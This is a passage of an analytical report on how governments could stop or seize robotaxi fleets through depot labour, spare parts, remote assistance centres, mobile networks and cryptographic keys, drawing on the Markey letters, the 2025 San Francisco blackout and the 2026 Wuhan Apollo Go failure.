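A government could forbid towing firms from working for the operating company, but the stopped cars would then stay in the street. The government would do better to tow them to its own pound. The company would lose each towed car for good, so the government would gradually seize the fleet.

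### What contractors could refuse to do

Waymo has long given much of its depot work to other companies. In Phoenix it hired the car rental company Avis to charge and clean its vehicles and help with brakes and tyres, but kept work on the sensors and other self-driving hardware in-house, according to Waymo's *Well-oiled and squeaky-clean* (2017). It chose Avis again for Dallas (Waymo, 2025). Under a similar arrangement, Moove takes care of the fleet, buildings and chargers while Waymo remains responsible for the driving technology, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Avomo maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, AV Fleet Tech reports. The French transport company Transdev supplies depot workers around San Francisco.

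Many of these contractors have other business that depends on governments. Avis rents cars at airports, which are often public property, and Transdev runs public transport for local authorities. If a government ordered them to stop servicing Waymo's cars, they would probably obey, even if Waymo fought the order. Contractors have also had some power to stop work themselves. After wildfires turned the sky over San Francisco orange in 2020, TechYes (2020) reported that Waymo let Transdev decide when it was safe to test the cars.

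The workers could also stop work without any order. In August 2026, 700 Transdev employees in Las Vegas went on strike after rejecting a contract offer, according to their union, the Teamsters (2026). They provide transport for disabled passengers and do not work on robotaxis, but a similar dispute could leave a depot without staff. Waymo would then depend on Transdev and its staff reaching a settlement.

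However, Waymo could replace many of these workers quickly. The depot worker Jalopnik describes got one week of training, and Waymo's office staff could learn to plug in a car in minutes. Sensor repair takes much longer to learn, but if Waymo still does this work in-house, as it did in 2017, no contractor can withhold it. To cut off the fleet's labour, a government would therefore have to ban the work itself, no matter who employs the workers.

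Contractors could be more useful to a government that had already seized the cars. It could hire the same people to charge and clean the cars, but they would probably need Waymo's software to diagnose a fault or calibrate a sensor.

### How quickly a fleet wears down

Suppose that somebody still plugs the cars in and wipes the sensors, but no mechanic comes. Each car needs a mechanic on average every τ days of driving, and the chance of needing one is the same every day, however recent the last service was. After t days, the share of cars still working is about

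S(t) = exp(−t/τ)

If τ is ten days, the fleet loses about a tenth of its remaining cars each day. Half are still working after a week.

| Average time until a car needs a mechanic (τ) | Working after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 72% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 days | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 37% |

The ten days are an assumption, but Uber's plans for a depot in Houston offer a rough check. AV Fleet Tech reports that the depot will have 15 maintenance bays and a little over 4 megawatts of power, about enough to charge 1,000 cars. If it serves 500 cars and each bay handles four a day, the bays could take 60 cars a day, and each car could visit about every eight days. Uber would be unlikely to pay for so many bays if it expected each car to need one only every few months, though some visits would be routine inspections that a company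 could skip.

In the model, a car either works or doesn't, but many faults leave a car partly usable. A car with a worn tyre can still drive slowly, and one with a failed side camera might be able to drive a simple route. The company decides how much risk to accept. If it kept half of the faulty cars on the road for another ten days, the fleet would shrink considerably more slowly but have more crashes.

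Holding cars back, as in a power cut, makes a bigger difference. A company with 1,000 cars could send out 250 and keep 750 in reserve. At a τ of ten days, it would lose 25 cars a day and could replace them from the reserve for 30 days. This assumes that parked cars don't develop faults, which is nearly true for tyres and brakes but less so for batteries and electronics.

New cars could also replace some of the losses. A robotaxi for Phoenix can pick up its first passenger less than 30 minutes after leaving Waymo's factory in nearby Mesa, and cars for other cities can start within hours of reaching their depot, according to In Business Magazine. Waymo needs almost 400 new cars a week to meet its 2026 target. At a τ of ten days, that many deliveries could sustain about 570 working cars without any repairs. A government would therefore have to stop deliveries as well as repairs.

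Faults also occur less evenly than the formula assumes. Tyres wear out with distance, so a company that put new ones on every car before a confrontation would have almost no tyre trouble for months. A hailstorm, however, could damage sensors on hundreds of cars in one afternoon.

### Parts that a local garage cannot supply

Tyres are easy to find. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet needs about 115 new sets weekly, and an ordinary tyre shop can supply them. Lidars, onboard computers and battery packs are harder to find because each fits only certain vehicles and comes from one or a few manufacturers.

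The number of weeks a stock of spares lasts is the number in store divided by the number that fail each week. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives 190 miles a day and breaks a sensor once every 200,000 miles, the fleet would need about 350 sensors a year. If 5 per cent of the cars' computers and 1 per cent of their battery packs fail each year, it would also need about 50 computers and 10 battery packs. A six-month stock would be half of those numbers and might fit in a corner of one depot.

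The fleet would shrink slowly even after the spare parts ran out. At these failure rates, about a third of the cars would stop working in the following year. Mechanics could reduce this loss by taking parts from broken cars. A car with a dead computer can still supply a battery and sensors, and most robotaxis carry several sensors of each kind. If every broken car supplied three usable parts, the company would lose about a tenth of its fleet in a year instead of a third. These failure rates are guesses, but even if the true rates were three times as high, most of the cars would still be working several months after deliveries stopped.

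The nearly 4,000 cars in Waymo's June recall were Jaguar I-PACEs, AV Fleet Tech reports. Jaguar no longer builds this model, so Waymo depends on remaining stocks of parts and on suppliers that still make them. Waymo's newer car, the Ojai, comes from a Chinese group, so the Chinese government could try to block deliveries of its body parts and battery packs. An American city has no means of doing this.

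In 2025 the US Department of Commerce adopted a rule restricting vehicle communications hardware and driving software with links to China or Russia. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that it strongly supports the rule. The restrictions apply by model year, so they affect future cars much more than those already on the road. To wear down an existing fleet, a government would also have to block its spare parts and wait for the vehicles to break down.

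### Whether labour and parts are chokepoints

The four tests give different results for each kind of work and for parts. The times in the table are for a company that finds no replacement.

| What the government cuts off | How concentrated? | How soon does the fleet stop? | How easily can the company replace it? | Whose territory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who plug in and clean | a few depots per city | within about a day | office staff at once, new workers in a week | the host country |
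| Mechanics and sensor specialists | the same depots | over weeks | staff from other cities, unless the government bars them | the host country |
| Recovery crews | scattered towing firms | gradually, as cars get stuck | easily, if other towing firms will help | the host country |
| Specialised parts | a few manufacturers | over months or years | slowly | often another country |

Plugging in the vehicles is the only one of these jobs that would stop a fleet within a day if nobody did it, but it is also the easiest to give to someone else. The mechanics are a better target, but the government would have to keep them away for weeks. A city might struggle, because Waymo could send mechanics from elsewhere and go to court to get them in, as it went to court over its depots in Santa Monica. A national government could ban the work across the whole country at once, though the ban would be less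 effective if robots could do the repairs.

A ban on repairs would also be hard to enforce, because a mechanic can change a tyre in any car park. To enforce it at the depots, police would have to guard the gates day and night, and they could then stop the fleet much sooner by keeping the cars inside than by blocking repairs.

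## Remote assistance staff

Remote assistance agents help robotaxis from offices that are often in another state and sometimes on another continent, so police cannot stop their work by blocking a depot. To cut a fleet off from them, a government would have to close the offices or break their connection to the cars. How soon the cars would then stop depends on how often they need help, which the companies keep secret.

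### One request, step by step

The car initiates requests for remote assistance. When a Waymo reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, its software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it may also request confirmation from an agent before the car drives on, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In its letter to Senator Markey, published with Interiano, Waymo said that its cars contact an agent when a situation is ambiguous, even if the software could confidently proceed alone.

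Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars, so whoever gets the request has to assess the scene from scratch. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see what the software plans to do next. The robotaxi company Motional gives its agents access only to the exterior cameras and sensors, so they cannot watch or listen to passengers.

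Sometimes a Waymo agent only has to check whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with a request for help, and the agent either approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

The car's software then compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. This check does not always work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator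 Edward J. Markey, cites the case.

The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent can then help another car. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If that is right, most requests are precautions, and the fleet could operate without them, though less safely.

The companies describe similar routines for when remote staff do not answer or cannot help. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, says its vehicles would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's agents cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

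These answers are less clear about a car that still has a connection and is waiting its turn for remote assistance. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wrote that he did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably deserves a lower automation rating than Waymo gives it.

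### Remote driving at walking pace

Of the seven companies Markey questioned, only Tesla allows its agents to take over the driving, at up to 10 miles per hour. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its software grants them access. Before taking over, an agent can nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems, lock or unlock its doors, or change its destination.

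Waymo has a more limited tool for cars that stop beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt such a car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Neither tool could keep a taxi service going. At 10 miles per hour, a five-mile trip takes half an hour and occupies one agent the whole time. But Tesla's power to change a car's destination might help a government that wanted to seize the fleet. If police took over Tesla's assistance centre and the staff cooperated, agents could perhaps send cars to a pound. Police would also need control of Tesla's internal software, because agents cannot choose which cars they connect to. The software assigns them to cars that have requested help.

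Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle researcher, rejects Waymo's sharp distinction between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an agent who tells a car what colour a traffic light is does part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. This matters a great deal for licensing and legal responsibility, but the ability to stop a fleet depends more on how often cars would be stuck without such answers.

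### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. Waymo gave the most figures in its reply. It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people if each works 40 hours a week.

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where they work for outside contractors under Waymo's supervision. The rest are in the United States, including the entire Event Response Team, which is made up of senior agents who deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad.

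| Company | Where the agents work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | no | not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | no | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Las Vegas | no | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States, sites not named | no | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | up to 10 mph, as a last resort | not given |
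| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | no, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | several US sites, not named | no | at worst 333 |

The latencies in the table are the time information takes to travel between a vehicle and an agent. They exclude the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and decide. Waymo compared its figures to the blink of an eye, which lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds. Markey's office replied that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds longer than its domestic one, and cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

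No research has established a similar limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second of delay probably makes little difference when an answer takes several seconds and the car does its own braking. The location of the Philippine centres matters more because American police cannot enter them.

None of the companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would let competitors judge its engineering progress. It also argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about how well its cars drive, and said that requests per mile had fallen. Motional reported that getting past unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. These are shares of the total, so they don't show how many requests there were.

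All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can drive safely without remote help. His office pointed out that a vehicle that stops safely because it cannot reach an agent has still stopped working. A safe stop protects passengers, but cars that pulled over and stayed there would also be enough for a government trying to shut down the fleet.

### How a queue forms

Since the companies won't publish their request rates, the following example uses assumed ones. The average number of busy agents, a, is

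a = N × r × s / 3,600

where N is the number of vehicles on the road, r is the number of requests per vehicle per hour that an agent has to answer, and s is the number of seconds an answer takes.

If 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average. With 70 on duty, almost no vehicle has to wait for a free agent.

If each car makes three requests an hour, 9,000 requests arrive every hour. Each agent can give 120 answers an hour, so 70 agents can answer only 8,400, and the queue starts to grow by 600 an hour. It would level off at about 130 cars, each waiting for almost a minute, because a car that is stopped and waiting has no new problems to report.

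Difficult questions disrupt the fleet far more because they take longer to answer. Suppose the cars still need help after every 20 minutes of driving, but each answer takes two minutes. The 70 agents can give only 2,100 answers an hour. Once the queue levelled off, each car would drive for 20 minutes and then wait for more than an hour, so over three-quarters of the fleet would be standing still at any time.

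Many requests at the same moment can also overload the agents, even if the total for the hour is modest. Suppose a power cut leads 800 cars to send a request at once, while ordinary requests keep 25 agents busy. The other 45 agents can answer 90 requests a minute, so the last car waits nearly nine minutes. The hour's total is only 3,800 requests, less than half of what the agents could handle if the requests were spread out.

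Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how many people a remote support centre needs when work arrives in batches like this. In their main case, a single car's system creates the batch by simulating many things that might happen next and sending each to a different person, so that advice is ready before the car needs it. They also mention bursts of requests and tightly packed groups of cars as possible sources of batches.

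As batches of requests get larger, the queue in the paper's model behaves more like a reservoir, rising suddenly with each batch and draining as agents work. The paper found that batches have "a pronounced effect" on performance and that managers should plan for them. Its calculations also suggest that staffing a remote centre takes far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

A standard formula shows how strong the effect can be. It applies to a centre that never runs out of agents, where requests arrive at random times in groups of B and the length of an answer varies randomly. If the average number of busy agents is a, the standard deviation (a measure of how far the number typically is from that average) is √(a(B + 1)/2). In the table, a is always 25 and only B changes.

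| Requests per group | Standard deviation | Agents needed to cover two standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 |
| 20 | 16 | 57 |
| 100 | 36 | 96 |

With groups of 100, a staff of 70 would sometimes be too small, although on average it would have 45 people to spare. A company can also guard against staff shortages by reducing demand. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

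### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The first firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to spend time moving it to make room for other crews, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing the agency wrote with the city's emergency services.

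Traffic lights failed across a large part of the city. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but also sent a spike of requests for confirmation. The agents fell behind, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations when its service was new and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. The SFCTA seems to confuse stops with cars when it writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on. The other 4 per cent is about 64 stops, which fits the 63 or more cars that people had to retrieve by hand. In at least four incidents, first responders recorded moving a car themselves.

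The backlog probably doesn't account for all the stops. Waymo told the state regulator that it isn't always possible to be certain whether a car needed its agent's help to continue without an expert review of each stop. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, so some requests may never have reached an agent. Smith suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo's system might have put requests in a bad order. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and an agent has to free the blocking car before the others can move.

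Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's own account supports his view, since the company admits that the agents could not keep up. But it has not published how long requests went unanswered, which would settle how much of the trouble the backlog caused.

The delays also affected emergency services. At 5:14 p.m. the city sent an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5:28, then again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after first calling about that car.

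Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline.

Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline and texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which reprints a San Francisco Chronicle article. At 5:46 p.m. he told her that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. He sent four more texts about blocked streets over the next three hours and spoke to her by phone. Lurie later told reporters that he had asked Waymo to "get the cars off the road immediately" and that the company had agreed.

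This demand may not be why Waymo stopped its service. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m., nine minutes after Lurie's first text, but the published messages don't show when the phone call took place. At 8:24 p.m. he was still asking whether the cars had left the roads completely. Mawakana replied that they had all pulled over or were heading back to base.

Suspending rides also did not clear the streets immediately. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, with the largest number between 6 and 8 p.m. Seven incidents blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is far too low because its staff were too busy to record everything. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo resumed service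 a day after the suspension.

A similar problem had occurred on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. According to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, the magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* that, according to these records, calls from San Francisco's traffic management centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Wilkins also writes that the 31 calls during the blackout went unanswered, but the city's filing describes long waits on hold.

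At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it has for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The supervisors could not make it answer. One of them, Bilal Mahmood, said the city has no power to regulate Waymo, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

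The software changes may matter most for anyone hoping to stop a fleet through its remote agents. Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. If this works, the cars would depend less on agents and send them fewer requests in another blackout. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to drive on without confirmation.

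### What closing a centre would achieve

Closing one of Waymo's four centres would probably have little effect. Waymo says its system automatically moves work to another centre if one fails, and that the company can bring in more agents. The system would handle a police raid much like any other outage. If Arizona shut the centre in its territory, the Waymos in Phoenix would therefore probably keep running.

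The American government could close the centres in Arizona and Michigan, which would leave about 35 agents on duty in the Philippines. If each car made one request per hour and each answer took 30 seconds, 3,000 cars would keep 25 of those agents busy on average, so most passengers might not notice. With the 4,000 cars Waymo had by October 2026, about 33 of the 35 would be busy on average, and queues would be common. But Waymo may have hired more agents since February.

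Losing the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, would harm Waymo more, because it would have nobody trained to talk to the police or send a tow truck after a crash. Waymo could certify some of its Philippine agents for this work, but training them would take time.

The Philippine government could close the other two centres, but the American agents would then take over. The two governments would have to act on the same day to remove all of Waymo's agents. Host countries such as Britain and Japan may have no centre to close, although Waymo told Markey that it plans to use a mix of local and international staff as it expands.

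Some smaller companies are much easier to cut off. May Mobility's agents all work at its headquarters in Ann Arbor, and Motional's all work at one centre in Las Vegas. With a court order, a few police officers could empty either place in an afternoon. Tesla has two centres, in Texas and California, so no single state could close both, but the federal government could.

Even a fleet that lost every agent would not stop at once. Suppose a car gets stuck and cannot continue without help once in every ten hours of driving on average. By the same formula as for breakdowns, half the cars would still be driving after about seven hours and 9 per cent after a day. That is close to how long an average car's battery lasts without charging. The company could keep the fleet running longer by using simple routes, changing the software so that cars proceed without confirmation, and sending field workers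 to free stuck cars.

The company would meanwhile try to replace its agents. Training new ones takes time, and Motional's course lasts about 60 days. But experienced agents need little more than a company computer, a secure login and a good connection, so they could probably resume work from a rented office or another country within days. A government that closed their building would also have to stop them from working elsewhere, or cut their connection to the cars.

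A city could also try to overwhelm the agents without acting against a centre directly. If it closed hundreds of streets or switched off its traffic lights, the cars might send more requests than the agents could answer. This would harm everyone else at least as much as the fleet, and most of the cars that stopped in December 2025 eventually drove on.

A national government could gain more by requiring agents to work in the country where the cars drive. Markey's office objects to Waymo's overseas agents on safety, privacy and security grounds. Moving their jobs to the United States would also make every agent subject to American court orders.

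## Servers, mobile networks and software

Remote assistance agents reach a robotaxi through a mobile network and the operating company's servers. The car also receives ride requests, maps and software updates over this connection, so a government that cut it would block those as well as human advice. But the car can still steer and brake using its onboard equipment. How soon it stops after losing the connection depends mainly on a rule the operating company wrote into its software.

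### What runs in the car and what runs elsewhere

Companies have a car's onboard computers do the driving because signals to and from remote staff take time and mobile connections can drop out for seconds at a time. A signal takes 0.3 seconds to reach one of Waymo's American assistance centres and come back, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 4 metres in that time.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how self-driving software is usually arranged. Perception software finds objects in camera, lidar and radar data, and prediction software estimates where they will go. Planning software then picks a legal path that avoids them, and the control system turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Some newer systems merge several of these steps.

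Servers outside the car do the work that can wait. They match cars with passengers, spread the fleet across the city, check that the right person is getting in, and send out maps and new software. The table shows estimates of what a car could still do without each function if its software let it keep driving.

| Remote function | Lost for a minute | Lost for a day | Lost for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
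| Trip assignment | finishes its current trip | takes no new bookings, but can drive routes loaded beforehand | the same |
| Fleet coordination | drives normally | may queue for chargers or wait in the wrong district | works if staff plan by hand |
| Remote assistance | drives on unless it is stuck | probably gets stuck and needs a field worker | works only with regular visits from field workers |
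| Passenger identity checks | keeps a new passenger waiting | carries only people whose codes it has stored | the same |
| Map updates | drives normally | misses new road closures | makes more mistakes where streets have changed |
| Software updates | drives normally | drives normally | drives as before, with known faults unrepaired |
| Renewal of login certificates | drives normally | usually drives normally | may be unable to log in when the connection returns |

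An ordinary robotaxi service would stop almost at once if it could no longer assign trips to its cars. But a company that only wanted to keep its cars moving could load a day's routes into each car by cable at the depot. A government could not stop a fleet by blocking maps and software updates, because losing them would affect the cars too slowly.

### Why a car stops when the connection fails

Many companies program their cars to respond to a lost connection with a minimal risk manoeuvre, the short piece of driving that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. In the letters to Senator Markey published with Interiano, Nuro wrote that its vehicles automatically enter a safe state if they lose connection completely. Motional's cars stop if the link fails while an agent is helping them, and Waymo's look for a place to pull over. Zoox said that its driving system can operate fully without remote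 staff and can also pull over by itself. Aurora has plans for keeping its lorries running through network disruptions.

Motional says its cars can still operate safely when communications are poor, but it stops them "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet. By this account, the cars do not need the link to drive, so Motional could update the software so that they finish their trips or return to the depot instead. Any company in conflict with a government could do the same.

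Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to make their cars more patient. Suppose the connection to each car drops k times a day for m seconds on average, and short gaps are more common than long ones, following the same kind of curve as the breakdowns in the repair model. If a car stops whenever a gap lasts longer than g seconds, a fleet of N cars makes

N × k × exp(−g/m)

unnecessary stops a day. With 1,000 cars, 20 gaps per car per day and an average gap of 10 seconds, a limit of 30 seconds causes about 1,000 stops a day. A limit of one minute causes about 50, and a limit of two minutes causes one every eight days. Real networks probably have more long gaps than this, which would push companies towards even longer limits.

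With a two-minute limit, cutting the connection would still stop a fleet much faster than cutting its power. If the company let disconnected cars drive for an hour, most of them could get back to a depot. A government might prefer this to an immediate stop, as long as the company did not send the cars out again.

### When a stopped car is the hazard

Stopping a car is meant to make it less likely to hit anything, but Tandon and colleagues argue that this works only if the traffic around it can adapt. In 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped at the same moment in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They stood close together in the traffic lanes and could not clear the road. Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network.

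Cars that pull over or stop can still obstruct traffic. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting in the same city and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered the car away by hand. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, although the paper does not claim that the delay made anyone's injuries worse.

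The paper collects incidents that officials and journalists noticed, but doesn't count stops that caused no problems. It therefore shows that stopping can be dangerous, but not how often. Some of its proposed remedies, such as more remote guidance and remote driving, need a working connection. They could help a car in Austin whose software can't work out how to proceed, but would have done little for the cars in North Beach that had lost their connection.

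If a government cut a fleet's connection at rush hour, many of the fleet's cars could stop this way at once. At four in the morning, fewer of them would be on the road, and they would have less traffic to block.

### The Wuhan failure

The failure of Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan is the best available example of such a stop. Police began receiving reports of stopped cars at about 8:57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). At least 100 cars stopped, some on elevated roads. The police and transport authorities sent people to help Apollo Go's staff deal with the cars.

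The number of passengers affected is not public. One told Chinese media that the car turned a corner and stopped, and that a screen then displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, AP reports. Nobody came. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, a customer service worker blamed a network fault and said it was fine to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, 凤凰网科技 reports.

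Some passengers spent nearly two hours in their cars. The doors opened, but people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters. Police reported no injuries, though 凤凰网科技 mentions several cases of other drivers hitting the stopped cars from behind.

The cause has not been officially established. Police cited a "system failure", based on a preliminary investigation. A commentary published 100 days later claimed that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which is consistent with the customer service worker's remark about the network. But a faulty command or a bad update from a working server could have had the same effect. Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that it would publish the findings, yet neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing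 robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

If the cars stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud, anyone who can break that connection can stop a fleet. If they stopped because of a bad command, a government that wanted to stop a fleet would need to control the servers or the people who run them.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the failure, which had stranded its cars for an evening. Later in April, three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety. China also stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add cars or enter new cities, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The review ended in late June, and some cities then began to issue licences again. By 3 August, after four months without the service,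 people could again order Apollo Go's cars in three Wuhan districts away from the busy centre.

China has since adopted national rules for such situations. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new standard sets out when and how a vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) confirms that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard also requires an override that deactivates the system, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but this is probably for people in the vehicle rather than a remote switch for the police.

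Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles require more staff. A company must send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes and have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with permission. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. At one officer for every three cars, a fleet of 1,000 would need about 333 officers on duty, compared with 23 agents at Waymo's ratio. A fleet under these rules would therefore depend on a large remote staff even if its cars coped well without a connection.

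### Who can command the whole fleet

The cars in Wuhan apparently stopped by accident, but an operating company can also call in its cars on purpose. Getting them back can be slow even when the company cooperates. During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars were still returning to base more than two hours after the company suspended rides.

An ordinary remote assistance agent could not give such an order. Waymo told Markey that an agent's account gives access only to the functions for which the agent has passed a test, and that agents cannot access the system that enforces this limit. Probably only a few engineers, who run the dispatch system or release new software, can command every car. To do the same, a government would need their cooperation, or their access codes and someone else who understood the system.

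The access codes are cryptographic keys. Waymo encrypts all communication between its cars and its servers and uses what it calls a mutually authenticated connection, in which each side has to prove its identity.

1. The company creates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, on its servers and stores the other, the public key, in every car.
2. When a car connects, it sends the server a new random number.
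3. The server uses the private key to compute a signature for that number.
4. The car checks the signature with the public key. If it is wrong, the car refuses the connection.
5. The car then proves its own identity to the server in the same way, with a private key of its own.

The public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Breaking a modern key typically takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, so a computer making a trillion attempts a second would need about 10 billion billion years. Companies also sign their software updates, so a car will not install a program from anyone else. May Mobility's system also rejects expired commands, which prevents anyone from recording a genuine command and resending it later.

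Police who towed away a hundred robotaxis would therefore have copies of the public key, which would not let them give orders to any car. They would also have each car's private key, probably inside a chip that resists copying, but each of these keys would at most let them impersonate that one car to the company's servers.

If the government raided the data centre and the engineers refused to help, it could switch the computers off but not use them. Companies often keep their most important private keys in special hardware that produces signatures but never reveals the key. Staff at Waymo and Tesla also need a physical security device to log in to the remote assistance tools, and the systems that control the whole fleet are presumably at least as well protected. Switching the computers off might still stop the fleet, because the cars would lose their connection.

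### Two cases of remote access

Someone with remote access to a stolen machine may be able to disable it, as happened with farm machinery taken from Ukraine. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol and had moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed businessman, said that the thieves were looking for a way round the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

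Such locks can sometimes be broken. Three months later, an Australian security researcher who calls himself Sick Codes showed at the hacking conference DEF CON that he could take full control of the computer behind a John Deere tractor's display. He needed months of work and direct access to the circuit board. A government with skilled engineers could probably do the same to a robotaxi, but unlocking one car's computer would not necessarily unlock the next. The engineers would also need driving software that worked without the company's servers.

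In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Norway's Oslo region, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL in a disused mine, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could update its bus's software and diagnose faults over the mobile network, and could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. VDL's bus could not receive software updates remotely.

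Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had ever misused its access, or that anyone could drive the bus remotely. It also found that the bus's outside connections ran through a single point, so Ruter's staff could easily isolate the bus. A bus with a human driver can keep running after it is isolated, but a robotaxi that has to stay connected would stop working. A host country therefore could not block a foreign manufacturer's commands this way without also stopping its own robotaxi service.

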